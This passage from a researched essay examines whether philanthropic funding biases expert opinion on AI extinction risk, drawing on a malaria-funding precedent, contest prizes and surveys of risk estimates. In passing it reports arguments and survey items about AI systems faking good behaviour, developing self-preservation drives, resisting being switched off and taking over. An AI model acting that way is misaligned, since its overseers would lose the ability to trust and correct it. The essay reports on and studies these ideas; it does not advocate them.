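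Kochi wrote that many leading malaria scientists were locked into a "cartel" whose linked funding gave each of them an interest in protecting the others' work. He said independent reviewers were becoming harder to find. He also accused the foundation of pressing the WHO to adopt the treatments it had paid to study. His example was a plan to give babies a malaria drug three times in their first year, at routine vaccination visits. Early studies had shown about 25 per cent fewer cases, but each dose protected for only a month, the drug occasionally caused deadly reactions and resistance to it was growing. Kochi said that when the WHO raised doubts, the foundation and its scientists responded with "intense and aggressive opposition".

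Tadataka Yamada, who led the foundation's global health work, replied that it did not second-guess its scientists or hold them captive, and that it encouraged "a lot of external review". The WHO's spokeswoman said the memo gave one department's view, and that committees that included people without Gates money set the agency's policies. Amir Attaran, a health policy expert at the University of Ottawa, thought Kochi was "dead right" and described groupthink in the Gates-financed policy groups he had dealt with.

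Kochi's memo is informed testimony, but it comes from an official whose agency was losing authority to the foundation. He described influence exerted through reviewers who depended on one another, as well as the foundation's power over policy. He did not compare what scientists believed before and after they received grants.

His example did not fully vindicate either side. In May 2008 the WHO was still evaluating the treatment, and *IPTi still in limbo, doubts remain* (Brieger, 2008) cited a new review that raised the possibility of long-term harm. But the Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of the Role of Intermittent Preventive Treatment for Malaria* (2008) then called it a promising strategy that deserved further investment. The WHO has recommended a version of it since 2010, according to MESA's *New WHO recommendations for perennial malaria chemoprevention in young children (PMC)* (2022),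 although for more than a decade only Sierra Leone adopted it.

The later endorsement suggests that Kochi could have been right about the cartel and too pessimistic about the treatment, but it doesn't entirely clear the foundation. The Institute of Medicine notes that the Gates Foundation had requested the committee's assessment and asked the committee to concentrate on the work of a research consortium that the foundation had funded. Scoop's *UN-Backed Initiative Receives $16 Million Grant To Fight Malaria In African Infants* describes the grants for five of the consortium's studies. Independent judges can still reach a biased verdict if one funder has paid for most of the evidence they review.

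The concentration of grants provoked a similar argument. David McCoy analysed $8.95 billion that the foundation gave to about 1,100 health organisations between 1998 and 2007. Nearly two-thirds went to 20 of them, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Research Study Raises Questions About Gates Foundation's Health Grants*. In a reply in The Lancet, *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*, a group of malaria grantees objected that McCoy had ignored the many organisations to which the big recipients passed money on. The objection was reasonable, but it was unlikely to reassure anyone who shared Kochi's suspicions, because the grantees depended on the foundation.

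Like AI risk research, the malaria case involved a dominant donor and a small circle of reviewers. But malaria scientists could count sick babies, which gave the outside committee something firmer to judge than competing arguments about a technology that does not yet exist.

### Moving researchers to a question or to an answer

Gates money also changed what malaria scientists worked on. KFF Health News' *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting* (2010) reports that Bill and Melinda Gates called for the worldwide eradication of malaria in 2007, and that their foundation began to emphasise a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease. Such a vaccine would not protect the vaccinated person from falling ill, so it makes sense mainly as part of an eradication effort.

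The foundation's goal led researchers to work on a new question, but it did not make them believe in eradication. Virtually no experts expected it within the Gateses' lifetimes, according to a 2008 news report carried by IDDO, an infectious disease data organisation, and Kochi thought that talking about it was counterproductive.

Studies of American education policy mostly concern this kind of agenda-setting. The Gates, Broad and Walton foundations all supported charter schools, new ways of evaluating teachers and the Common Core, a set of shared school standards. Reckhow argues in *More than Patrons* that the foundations' alignment with the federal Department of Education led states to adopt the standards and evaluations quickly, but that the foundations' larger role had drawbacks. According to an interview in the education magazine Kappan, some of the largest donors often funded the same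 organisations, which increased their influence.

Sarah Reckhow and Megan Tompkins-Stange, who had spent five years interviewing foundation insiders, planned to trace how foundation-funded research affected the debate on teacher quality. According to the William T. Grant Foundation's *Financing the Policy Discourse*, they expected such research to influence the debate by introducing new concepts, raising awareness of problems, supplying the language for solutions and reducing uncertainty. All of these can change a debate without changing experts' opinions. Christopher Lubienski, who led a related study, told the Illinois News Bureau that some donor-backed groups mainly collect and promote research that suits their funders, and do not necessarily produce any themselves.

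The education research applies better to AI policy groups in Washington than to laboratories. It is also weak evidence that foundation money caused the reforms, because the Department of Education wanted many of the same ones, and some might have happened without it.

Donors have almost certainly led more people to study AI risk. Some of the largest funder's grantees would presumably be studying something else without its money. If donors had filled all 50 posts in the opening example without knowing applicants' views, and 20 per cent of applicants saw high risk, there would be far more papers about catastrophe, but the share of researchers who thought it likely would still be 20 per cent. A legislator who judged the danger by the number of papers would be misled, even though no researcher's risk estimate had changed.

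The two are harder to separate in AI than in malaria, because some AI research questions already contain part of an answer. People of any opinion might study "How likely is a superintelligence to escape control?", but "How can we stop a superintelligence from escaping control?" mostly attracts people who think it might escape. A donor who pays only for work on the second question will employ a worried group, even without asking anyone for a risk estimate.

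A donor could reduce this problem by paying convinced doubters to work on the first question and renewing their grants if they remained unconvinced. The Gates Foundation's eradication goal persisted even though some experts thought it unrealistic. If people with low risk estimates can build careers on AI safety grants and say openly that the danger is small, the donors' money has probably done more to draw attention to the danger than to produce agreement about its size.

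## Whether dissent is penalised inside the field

Donors could bias expert opinion by making doubters too nervous to speak, even if they never rejected anyone for their views. The best-known complaints about this come mostly from people who feared losing funding rather than people who lost it, and few of them thought the danger from AI was exaggerated. Two funders offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could show that the funders' own estimates were wrong.

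### Cremer and Kemp's paper

In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a long critique of how their own field studied human extinction. At the time, Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had received more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy, and Kemp worked at the Cambridge research centre that Tallinn co-founded.

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argued that the field relied on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines three uncommon beliefs. Transhumanists hope that technology will turn people into beings with longer and richer lives. Total utilitarians want to maximise total well-being across everyone who ever lives. Strong longtermists think that effects on the far future often outweigh the needs of people alive today. Together these beliefs can lead to odd conclusions. Under one influential definition, a billion years of sustainable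 and fair human life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp doubted that most people would agree, and they thought it dangerous to let a small elite with billionaire backers decide which risks everyone should run.

Cremer and Kemp also criticised the field's methods. Researchers defined an existential risk as a threat to humanity's "potential" without specifying how much potential had to be lost or how probable the loss had to be, so two careful people could classify the same danger differently. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study the likelihood of catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction, and wanted citizens to have more say over policy.

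Their complaint about AI was almost the opposite of the one that critics of the funders make now. They objected that Toby Ord, who ranked AI as the largest existential risk of the next century in his book *The Precipice*, had relied on a questionable survey of machine learning researchers, but also that he recommended research on making advanced AI safe instead of delaying or stopping it. People in the field seemed to them much more willing to ban dangerous biology than advanced AI, and they suggested that this might be because AI is central to the techno-utopian future. A reader who agreed with them could easily end up supporting the ban in the Statement on Superintelligence.

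Cremer described how colleagues had received the paper in a forum post, also called *Democratising Risk*. The published text was the 28th version and incorporated comments from more than 20 reviewers. Senior scholars had told the authors in private that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cost them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Some had tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending donors. The authors lost friends, collaborators and mentors. Others thanked them privately and admitted they would not have dared to write the paper. Cremer added that she and Kemp did not know whether the fears about funding were warranted.

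Several funders answered in the comments. One promised that the paper would not count against the authors or their institutions in his decisions. A commenter from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had predicted that funders would be angry did not speak for the organisation, and the head of EA Funds, another grantmaker, said his organisation was interested in funding such criticism. Some readers criticised the paper itself. One thought it covered too much and often asserted its case instead of arguing it, and asked whether the threat to funding was "real or imagined".

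Cremer and the funders may all have been telling the truth. Researchers can fear a donor who would not punish them, and the donor will never learn about the drafts they abandon. But her account of the threat consists of unnamed colleagues' guesses about what donors would do. She also reported that the reviewers who identified most with effective altruism reacted worst. That could be tribal loyalty, though people who share a movement's ideas will also sincerely find more to dislike in an attack on those ideas.

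The commenters then argued about whether donors should punish dissent. One thought it proper to stop funding someone who kept making bad arguments. Another replied that funding should never depend on agreeing with the funder, and a third asked whether an animal rights charity couldn't prefer applicants who care about animals. All three had a point, which makes the problem hard to fix. A grantmaker who believes AI is dangerous will tend to find arguments for that conclusion stronger, and so may turn down doubters even while trying to judge only the quality of their work.

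*EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, a later forum post, gives two reasons for distrusting the funders' promises: few deep critiques seem to win funding, and the grantmakers have very similar backgrounds and opinions. The shortage of funded critiques is as hard to interpret as the shortage of right-of-centre proposals on AI policy.

### A study of the field's culture

Shazeda Ahmed, then at Princeton, and her colleagues looked for less direct pressures. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they asked how people worried about AI risk had built and maintained a community. They studied four settings where its members meet or produce knowledge: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) classifies their work as ethnography, the close observation of how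 a group lives and works.

Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of deciding what is true. They use an imaginary computer science student to show how someone joins. She joins a campus group, reads a book about superintelligence, follows the debates on the forums and chooses a career in AI risk. She takes a job building language models and, in her spare time, reads safety papers from the same forums. At every stage the people who advise her also supply the research she reads. Money helped the community grow, and Ahmed and colleagues single out the FTX Future Fund, which gave grants to organisations, media and individuals that spread the community's ideas.

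According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, the study also found that members rely heavily on trust and reputation, which could lead to a monoculture. A doubter in such a community might do badly without anyone deciding to punish her. She might get fewer introductions and invitations, and lukewarm references when a grantmaker asked about her. The paper proposes a code of practice that would require researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders could check their claims. This would help expose mistakes, but it would do little for someone whose friends had stopped recommending her.

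Ahmed and colleagues described one community in depth but did not cover others, including the researchers of present-day harms with whom it often quarrels. Their study therefore can't establish that AI safety is more insular than other young fields. Climate scientists also have conferences, career advisers, forecasts and prizes. Describing how ideas circulate doesn't show what happens to people who reject them, either. Finding that out would require comparing how often donors renewed the grants of researchers with similar records but different risk estimates.

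Some dissent survives within the field. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts in the field, reported more opposition than the interviewer expected to standard views, such as the belief that the main threat is a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals. The sample was small and excluded anyone who had given up and left the field.

A doubter who leaves the field may also face constraints in mainstream computer science. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the editors of the *First Monday* special issue on AI and power that included Ahmed's study. They complained that the "power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists limited what researchers could publish in mainstream computer science. The AI risk field's separation from universities probably makes dissent riskier. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*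 describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. Annoying a donor is riskier for an employee of a small charity, who may depend on that donor for next year's salary, than for a tenured professor.

### Prizes for changing the funders' minds

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund announced a contest for arguments that would change its mind about AI. Beckstead, its chief executive, wrote that it was quite possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", and that the fund wanted to know quickly because hundreds of millions of dollars depended on the answer. He published his probabilities about AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that could cheaply do any job a person can do) and how much an argument would have to change them to win a large prize.

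| Claim | Beckstead's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

The contest slightly favoured optimists, because a weaker argument could win the same money if it was reassuring. An argument needed a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 against catastrophe to lower the first estimate from 15 to 7 per cent, but about 3.1 in favour to raise it to 35 per cent. The gap was wider for the $1.5 million prize, which required ratios of about 5.7 and 17 respectively.

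Beckstead's figures were also lower than his critics might have guessed. He said his forecast for AGI was spread across the century, with about twice as much weight at the start as at the end, which gives roughly a 42 per cent chance by 2070. Multiplying that by 15 per cent gives about a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe by this route, so an applicant who put it at 5 per cent would hardly have disagreed with him.

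The fund judged its own contest, and Beckstead conceded that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on a cause would admit to a mistake. As a check, a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, could recommend a prize of at least $200,000 for an entrant whom the fund had wrongly denied one of the large prizes. This check was never tested because FTX went bankrupt before the deadline, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

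Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a successor contest with much smaller prizes, totalling $225,000. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists the six winners, chosen from 135 entries. The two first prizes, of $50,000 each, went to arguments against the funder's own outlook. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. They reasoned that interest rates would otherwise have been high, because people who expect to become rich or die soon have little reason to save. Quintin Pope argued against the idea that human evolution gives us reason to expect an AI's abilities to leap suddenly beyond its makers' control.

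David Wheaton won $37,500 for arguing that AI systems by default have less than a 1 per cent chance of learning to fake good behaviour while pursuing other goals. Zach Freitas-Groff won the same amount for estimating the chance of an AI takeover from comparable classes of events. Michael Cohen and Alex Bates won the third prizes, of $25,000, Cohen for arguing that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and Bates for reworking the usual forecasts to allow for uncertainty about each input.

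Most of these entries support lower estimates of risk or later dates for AI, but not all the winners were sceptics. Cohen has warned that AI trained by other methods could be catastrophic. Schukraft noted that the judges did not endorse every conclusion and sometimes rewarded a clear argument that they rejected. Still, a funder that wanted to suppress doubts would be unlikely to pay for them and then publish the list.

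### Prize money against a salary

The 2023 contest paid out an average of $1,667 per entry, less than four days' pay for a Horizon fellow on $113,000 a year. Suppose a researcher lives on a grant of $100,000 a year and would go six months without pay if she lost it. If she thinks publishing a low risk estimate would raise her chance of losing the grant by 5 percentage points, publishing carries an expected loss of $2,500, more than the average payout per entry. A very good writer with a one-in-ten chance of a first prize would come out ahead, with expected winnings of $5,000. Prizes can therefore draw out a few excellent dissenting essays while most doubters keep quiet for sound financial reasons.

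Essay contests are also one-off events, whereas programmes that guide people into the field run every year. In a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving's training and recruitment team, 60 per cent of respondents named something the team was funding among the four biggest influences on their careers, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, written by a team member. A quarter of them named university groups and a fifth named 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. The survey asked about careers, not opinions, and the team had an interest in finding that its grants mattered. Even so, these programmes have probably influenced more careers than any essay contest.

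Steady jobs for people worried about AI risk create an incentive to share that worry, which only steady jobs for doubters could offset. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, says it has provided some. Its spokesman told Politico that "many" of its AI policy grantees do not particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. It also committed $6.3 million over three years to the Forecasting Research Institute, whose forecasting tournament it later called the best recent challenge to its views on AI. These answer the critics better than any prize would. But "many" could mean a tenth of the grantees or more than half, and some may have been hired to work on chip exports or cybersecurity, where nobody would ask for their risk estimate. Coefficient could settle much of the argument by publishing renewal rates for grantees with high and low risk estimates.

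### Grantees who went the other way

Some people funded by the donors have gone on to do what many of the donors' friends fear. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had all worked at Epoch AI, founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Open Philanthropy had provided most of Epoch's funding, and some effective altruists were furious that charitable money had trained people to speed up AI. Coefficient continued to support Epoch and has since committed the $68 million mentioned earlier.

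The founders of Mechanize spent years on a donor's payroll without becoming advocates of a halt. Their departure could still have raised the average risk estimate among the experts who remained. Suppose a charity employs ten people, seven of whom put the risk at 25 per cent and three at 5 per cent, for an average of 19 per cent. If the three optimists leave to start a company, the average rises to 25 per cent, even if nobody pushed them out and they left for more interesting work.

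Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, complains of a different pressure. In a podcast introduced in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025), he claimed that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. According to Habryka, it was no longer enough for a project to be good and carry little risk of embarrassment, because the low risk also had to be obvious. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, had given a more favourable account, describing Good Ventures as among the most open and flexible of the AI funders his team advised. Both accounts could be accurate if the other funders were even more restrictive.

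The pressure Habryka describes would favour respectable, moderate people, whose risk estimates could be higher or lower than those of the applicants they displaced. Habryka is himself deeply worried about AI, and he was not complaining that donors punish optimists. A donor worried about his reputation might well avoid a researcher who calls the danger imaginary, but he would have at least as much reason to avoid one who predicts the end of the world, or a group like PauseAI US that holds street protests.

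## Whether funded experts see more risk than others

People who work close to the donors' money do see more risk than other experts. In February 2026, before a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, 59 attendees agreed to publish their estimates of the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power by 2100. Their median was 25 per cent. A December 2024 survey that asked machine-learning researchers in general a similar question found a median of 10 per cent, and forecasters with excellent records have given less than 1 per cent. Critics are therefore right that there is a gap, but these studies give much weaker evidence about why people hold their views than about which groups hold them.

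### Specialists and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, made the best-known direct comparison in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran for four months in 2022. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that the 169 forecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other danger. Eighty were experts on AI, nuclear war, disease, climate or existential risk in general, and 89 were superforecasters. The organisers found the experts by contacting universities, companies and groups that work on existential risk, and by advertising online.

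The organisers asked AI specialists and superforecasters for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, counting fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. The specialists gave a median of 3 per cent and the superforecasters 0.38 per cent. For AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12 and 2.1 per cent respectively.

About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meet-up, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. This fits the critics' account, but attending a meet-up is a weak connection to the movement, and the figure covers all the experts, not only those on AI. The two groups also differed in training and in how they qualified to take part.

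Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved the other much, even though the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried other people would be. Someone who mostly talks to worried colleagues could easily make that mistake, whether or not they have a grant.

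In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with only 22 people, whom it chose because they disagreed strongly. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven worried specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other members of the EA community had suggested the specialists. The gap between the groups is therefore not evidence about experts in general, but the project was a serious attempt to find out why such people disagree.

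The median sceptic initially put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10 per cent, and the median worried participant put it at 25 per cent. Eight weeks later, the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent. The institute considered four explanations.

- Ignorance of the other side's case: this was probably not the reason, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.
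- Different expectations for the years to 2030: these explained little. One of the best questions the participants found would close only about 5 per cent of the gap when its answer became known.
- Different expectations for the longer term: these mattered a lot. Both groups thought that AI better than humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking would very probably arrive by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450.
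- Different ways of reasoning: these mattered too. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

Funding was not on the list, but the institute found that both groups would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. That could reflect sensible respect for informed colleagues or the influence of group identity that Kwak described among bank regulators.

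The sceptics' answers count against the idea that donors simply buy high estimates. Open Philanthropy paid for a project in which sceptics worked for weeks and still put the risk at about one in 800. It also committed millions of dollars to the institute whose tournament produced the other very low figure. But superforecasters' careers don't usually depend on AI safety grants, so their answers don't show how people who do depend on those grants would behave.

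### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has received grants from Open Philanthropy, has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published in any of six leading conferences and journals. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views on risk. The team offered payment, typically $50, and 15 per cent of the people it contacted responded.

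Each respondent saw one of three versions of the main question, which the team assigned at random.

| What the respondent had to estimate | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|
| The chance that advances in AI will wipe out humanity or cause a comparably severe and lasting loss of human power | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| The chance of the same outcome through human inability to control advanced AI | 10% |

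Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so the third probability can't really be higher than the first, but the respondents' median estimate for it was twice as high. Depending on the version of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent.

AI Impacts carried out the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10 per cent. After removing people it had invited by mistake, the team analysed 1,580. On the first version of the question, the median rose from 5 to 10 per cent, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can move from 5 to 10 when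 only a few people change their minds.

A quarter of the respondents gave 1 per cent or less and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania concludes from this spread that the field "can't agree on anything". Mechanize, an automation company founded by former Epoch employees, sponsored his post. Respondents were also split on how fast AI should develop over the next five years, with 34 per cent preferring faster development and 34 per cent preferring slower.

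Nine in ten people did not reply, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calculated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, the true share putting the risk at 10 per cent or more would be about 20 per cent, not the 40 per cent the survey appeared to show. The same correction would cut the December 2024 survey's figure from 51 per cent to about 26 per cent, which would still leave about a quarter of the profession seeing at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

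AI Impacts has a good reply to the concern that its 2023 survey drew people already interested in smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject also gave a median of 5 per cent, and they had no obvious reason to seek out the survey. Only about a tenth of respondents described the subject as a particular interest.

Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the extinction question, and the article drew attention to the links with effective altruism. AI Impacts answers that it has little reason to please funders, because such work has been easy to fund and it spends much of the money on payments that reduce bias. The point about payments is persuasive, but the one about easy funding is less so, since donors may give readily because they like what the surveys tend to show.

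The surveys' results over time are a better defence. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5 per cent in 2016, when Open Philanthropy had just begun to give heavily to AI safety, and still 5 per cent in 2023. If the donors' money made the whole profession more pessimistic in those years, the effect was too small to change the median. A shift among the few hundred people the donors paid directly, however, would barely have changed it either.

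Question wording can change the results far more than this. When researchers gave one group examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", the group's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower, according to AI Impacts. In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers that Portfolio cites, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could name anything. A less demanding definition of catastrophe raises estimates. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thought 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe within five years, with catastrophe defined as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Comparing a grantee's risk estimate with another expert's is informative only if both answered the same question.

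### What safety researchers believe

Surveys of the whole profession include too few safety researchers to show how they differ from their colleagues. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports the two groups separately. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, a training programme Field was affiliated with. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table gives each group's average.

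| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

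The safety researchers were clearly more worried than the others, though not about everything. They were only a little more likely to expect AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, but far more doubtful that people could switch the AI off. Academics and industry researchers also agreed on average that their colleagues should be concerned about catastrophe, though they leaned towards thinking the risks were overstated.

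The sample of safety researchers is tiny, probably seven people, since every average reported for them is a multiple of one-seventh. A group that small from one fellowship can't represent the field, and because the fellowship trains people for careers in AI safety, one would expect them to be worried about AI risk.

Field also tested respondents' knowledge and found that 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The least worried respondents knew least about such concepts, and Field infers that better teaching would help. But their doubts may explain their ignorance rather than result from it, since people who think the danger is imaginary have little reason to learn its vocabulary. The most worried respondents knew slightly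 less about practical machine learning.

### A broader panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, as its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios, a slow one in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

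| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even in the rapid scenario, the panel's median estimate for 2100 is slightly below the 12 per cent that the tournament's AI specialists gave in 2022 for a disaster of the same size. AI advanced a great deal over the next four years, which should have raised estimates if anything. The most likely reason for the lower figure is that the panel includes economists and others who don't specialise in AI risk, so the choice of experts may affect the estimates as much as those four years of progress.

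Superforecasters gave a 70 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, while the median expert gave 62 per cent. The two groups' disagreement in the earlier studies was about whether AI could kill nearly everyone.

The Forecasting Research Institute misdescribed a result from its LEAP panel. It reported an average forecast of 23 per cent as the probability of rapid progress, but respondents had been guessing what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid. The institute corrected the mistake after a reader pointed it out, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

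### Other reasons for the gap

People without AI safety grants can be far more worried about AI than the average researcher. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience how likely AI was to cause extinction or severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50 per cent, twice the median among leaders at the 2026 summit. The question was worded slightly differently from the one in the AI Impacts survey, and people chose from ranges instead of writing a number, but most of the difference probably came from who chose to attend. Few of the audience can have been living on AI safety grants. If worried people will attend an evening event on AI risk, many of them will also apply for jobs in the field.

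People who study AI risk may also become more worried for good reasons rather than because of their funding, just as an engineer who inspects a bridge may have better grounds to fear its collapse than the drivers who cross it. AI Impacts found in 2023 that researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates of the risk than those who had not. But the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration hardly changed their views after 80 hours of reading and argument. The arguments may be weaker than the worried group thinks, or 80 hours may be too short to overturn a settled view of how the world works.

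A reader of the institute's results suggested that a desire to matter, unrelated to money, could bias people who work on AI safety, since they may be among the most important people in history if they are right. A superforecaster, by contrast, would lose almost nothing by raising an estimate from 0.1 per cent to 2 per cent. The desire to matter could bias a volunteer as easily as a grantee, and blind grants would do little to remove it.

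### Four prominent experts

Geoffrey Hinton worked for Google for a decade and left in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists him at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. Before he raised the alarm, he was paid mainly by an AI company, so EA grants are a poor explanation of his views. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts his risk estimate at about 50 per cent, a figure it took from a list on PauseAI's website. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", and added that nobody knows how to estimate it. The second figure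 covers only deaths within ten years, so he hasn't necessarily become less worried.

Stuart Russell was worried about AI risk before Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, funded his work. In 2014 he published *Of Myths and Moonshine*, one of the texts that Field gave his respondents to read. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to start the research centre he leads at the University of California, Berkeley. The grant can't have created his concern, but it let him train students and hire colleagues, so it may have increased the number of experts who share it.

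It is harder to tell whether funding influenced Yoshua Bengio. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million to his institute in Montreal and its partners for research on AI safety, but he did not become a prominent voice on extinction risk until 2023. He attributes this to AI advancing much faster than he had expected. Six years is a long time for a grant to take effect, though the grant could have made him more willing to take the subject seriously when ChatGPT appeared. LawZero, the non-profit he launched in 2025, has received money from Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, so those ties are relevant to assessing what he says now.

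Yann LeCun worked for Meta for about twelve years before leaving to start his own AI company, and *The Economics of p(doom)* puts his estimate of the risk at zero. Meta would have lost a great deal if governments had restricted AI, so a critic who discounts Russell's warnings because of his grants should discount LeCun's reassurances at least as much. But Hinton and LeCun each spent ten years or more at a large technology company and reached opposite conclusions, so their employers evidently did not determine their views. Four famous people are also too few to support a conclusion about experts in general.

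### Who has predicted AI progress better

So far, experts have predicted the speed of AI progress better than superforecasters, though both groups have underestimated it. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave an 8.6 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 (8.6 ÷ 2.3) in the experts' favour.

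The newer panel has made similar mistakes. Its median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. Machine-learning researchers have also revised their forecasts. In 2016 they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, and by December 2024 they had moved that date to 2042.

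People in or near the AI safety movement have done better on some questions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, collected predictions for 2025. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says the combined forecast was about right on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention. An Economist editorial, carried by Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, is mostly critical of the movement but calls effective altruists' repeated success in predicting rapid progress "impressive". The editorial doesn't count their failed predictions, so it isn't a fair assessment of their forecasting record.

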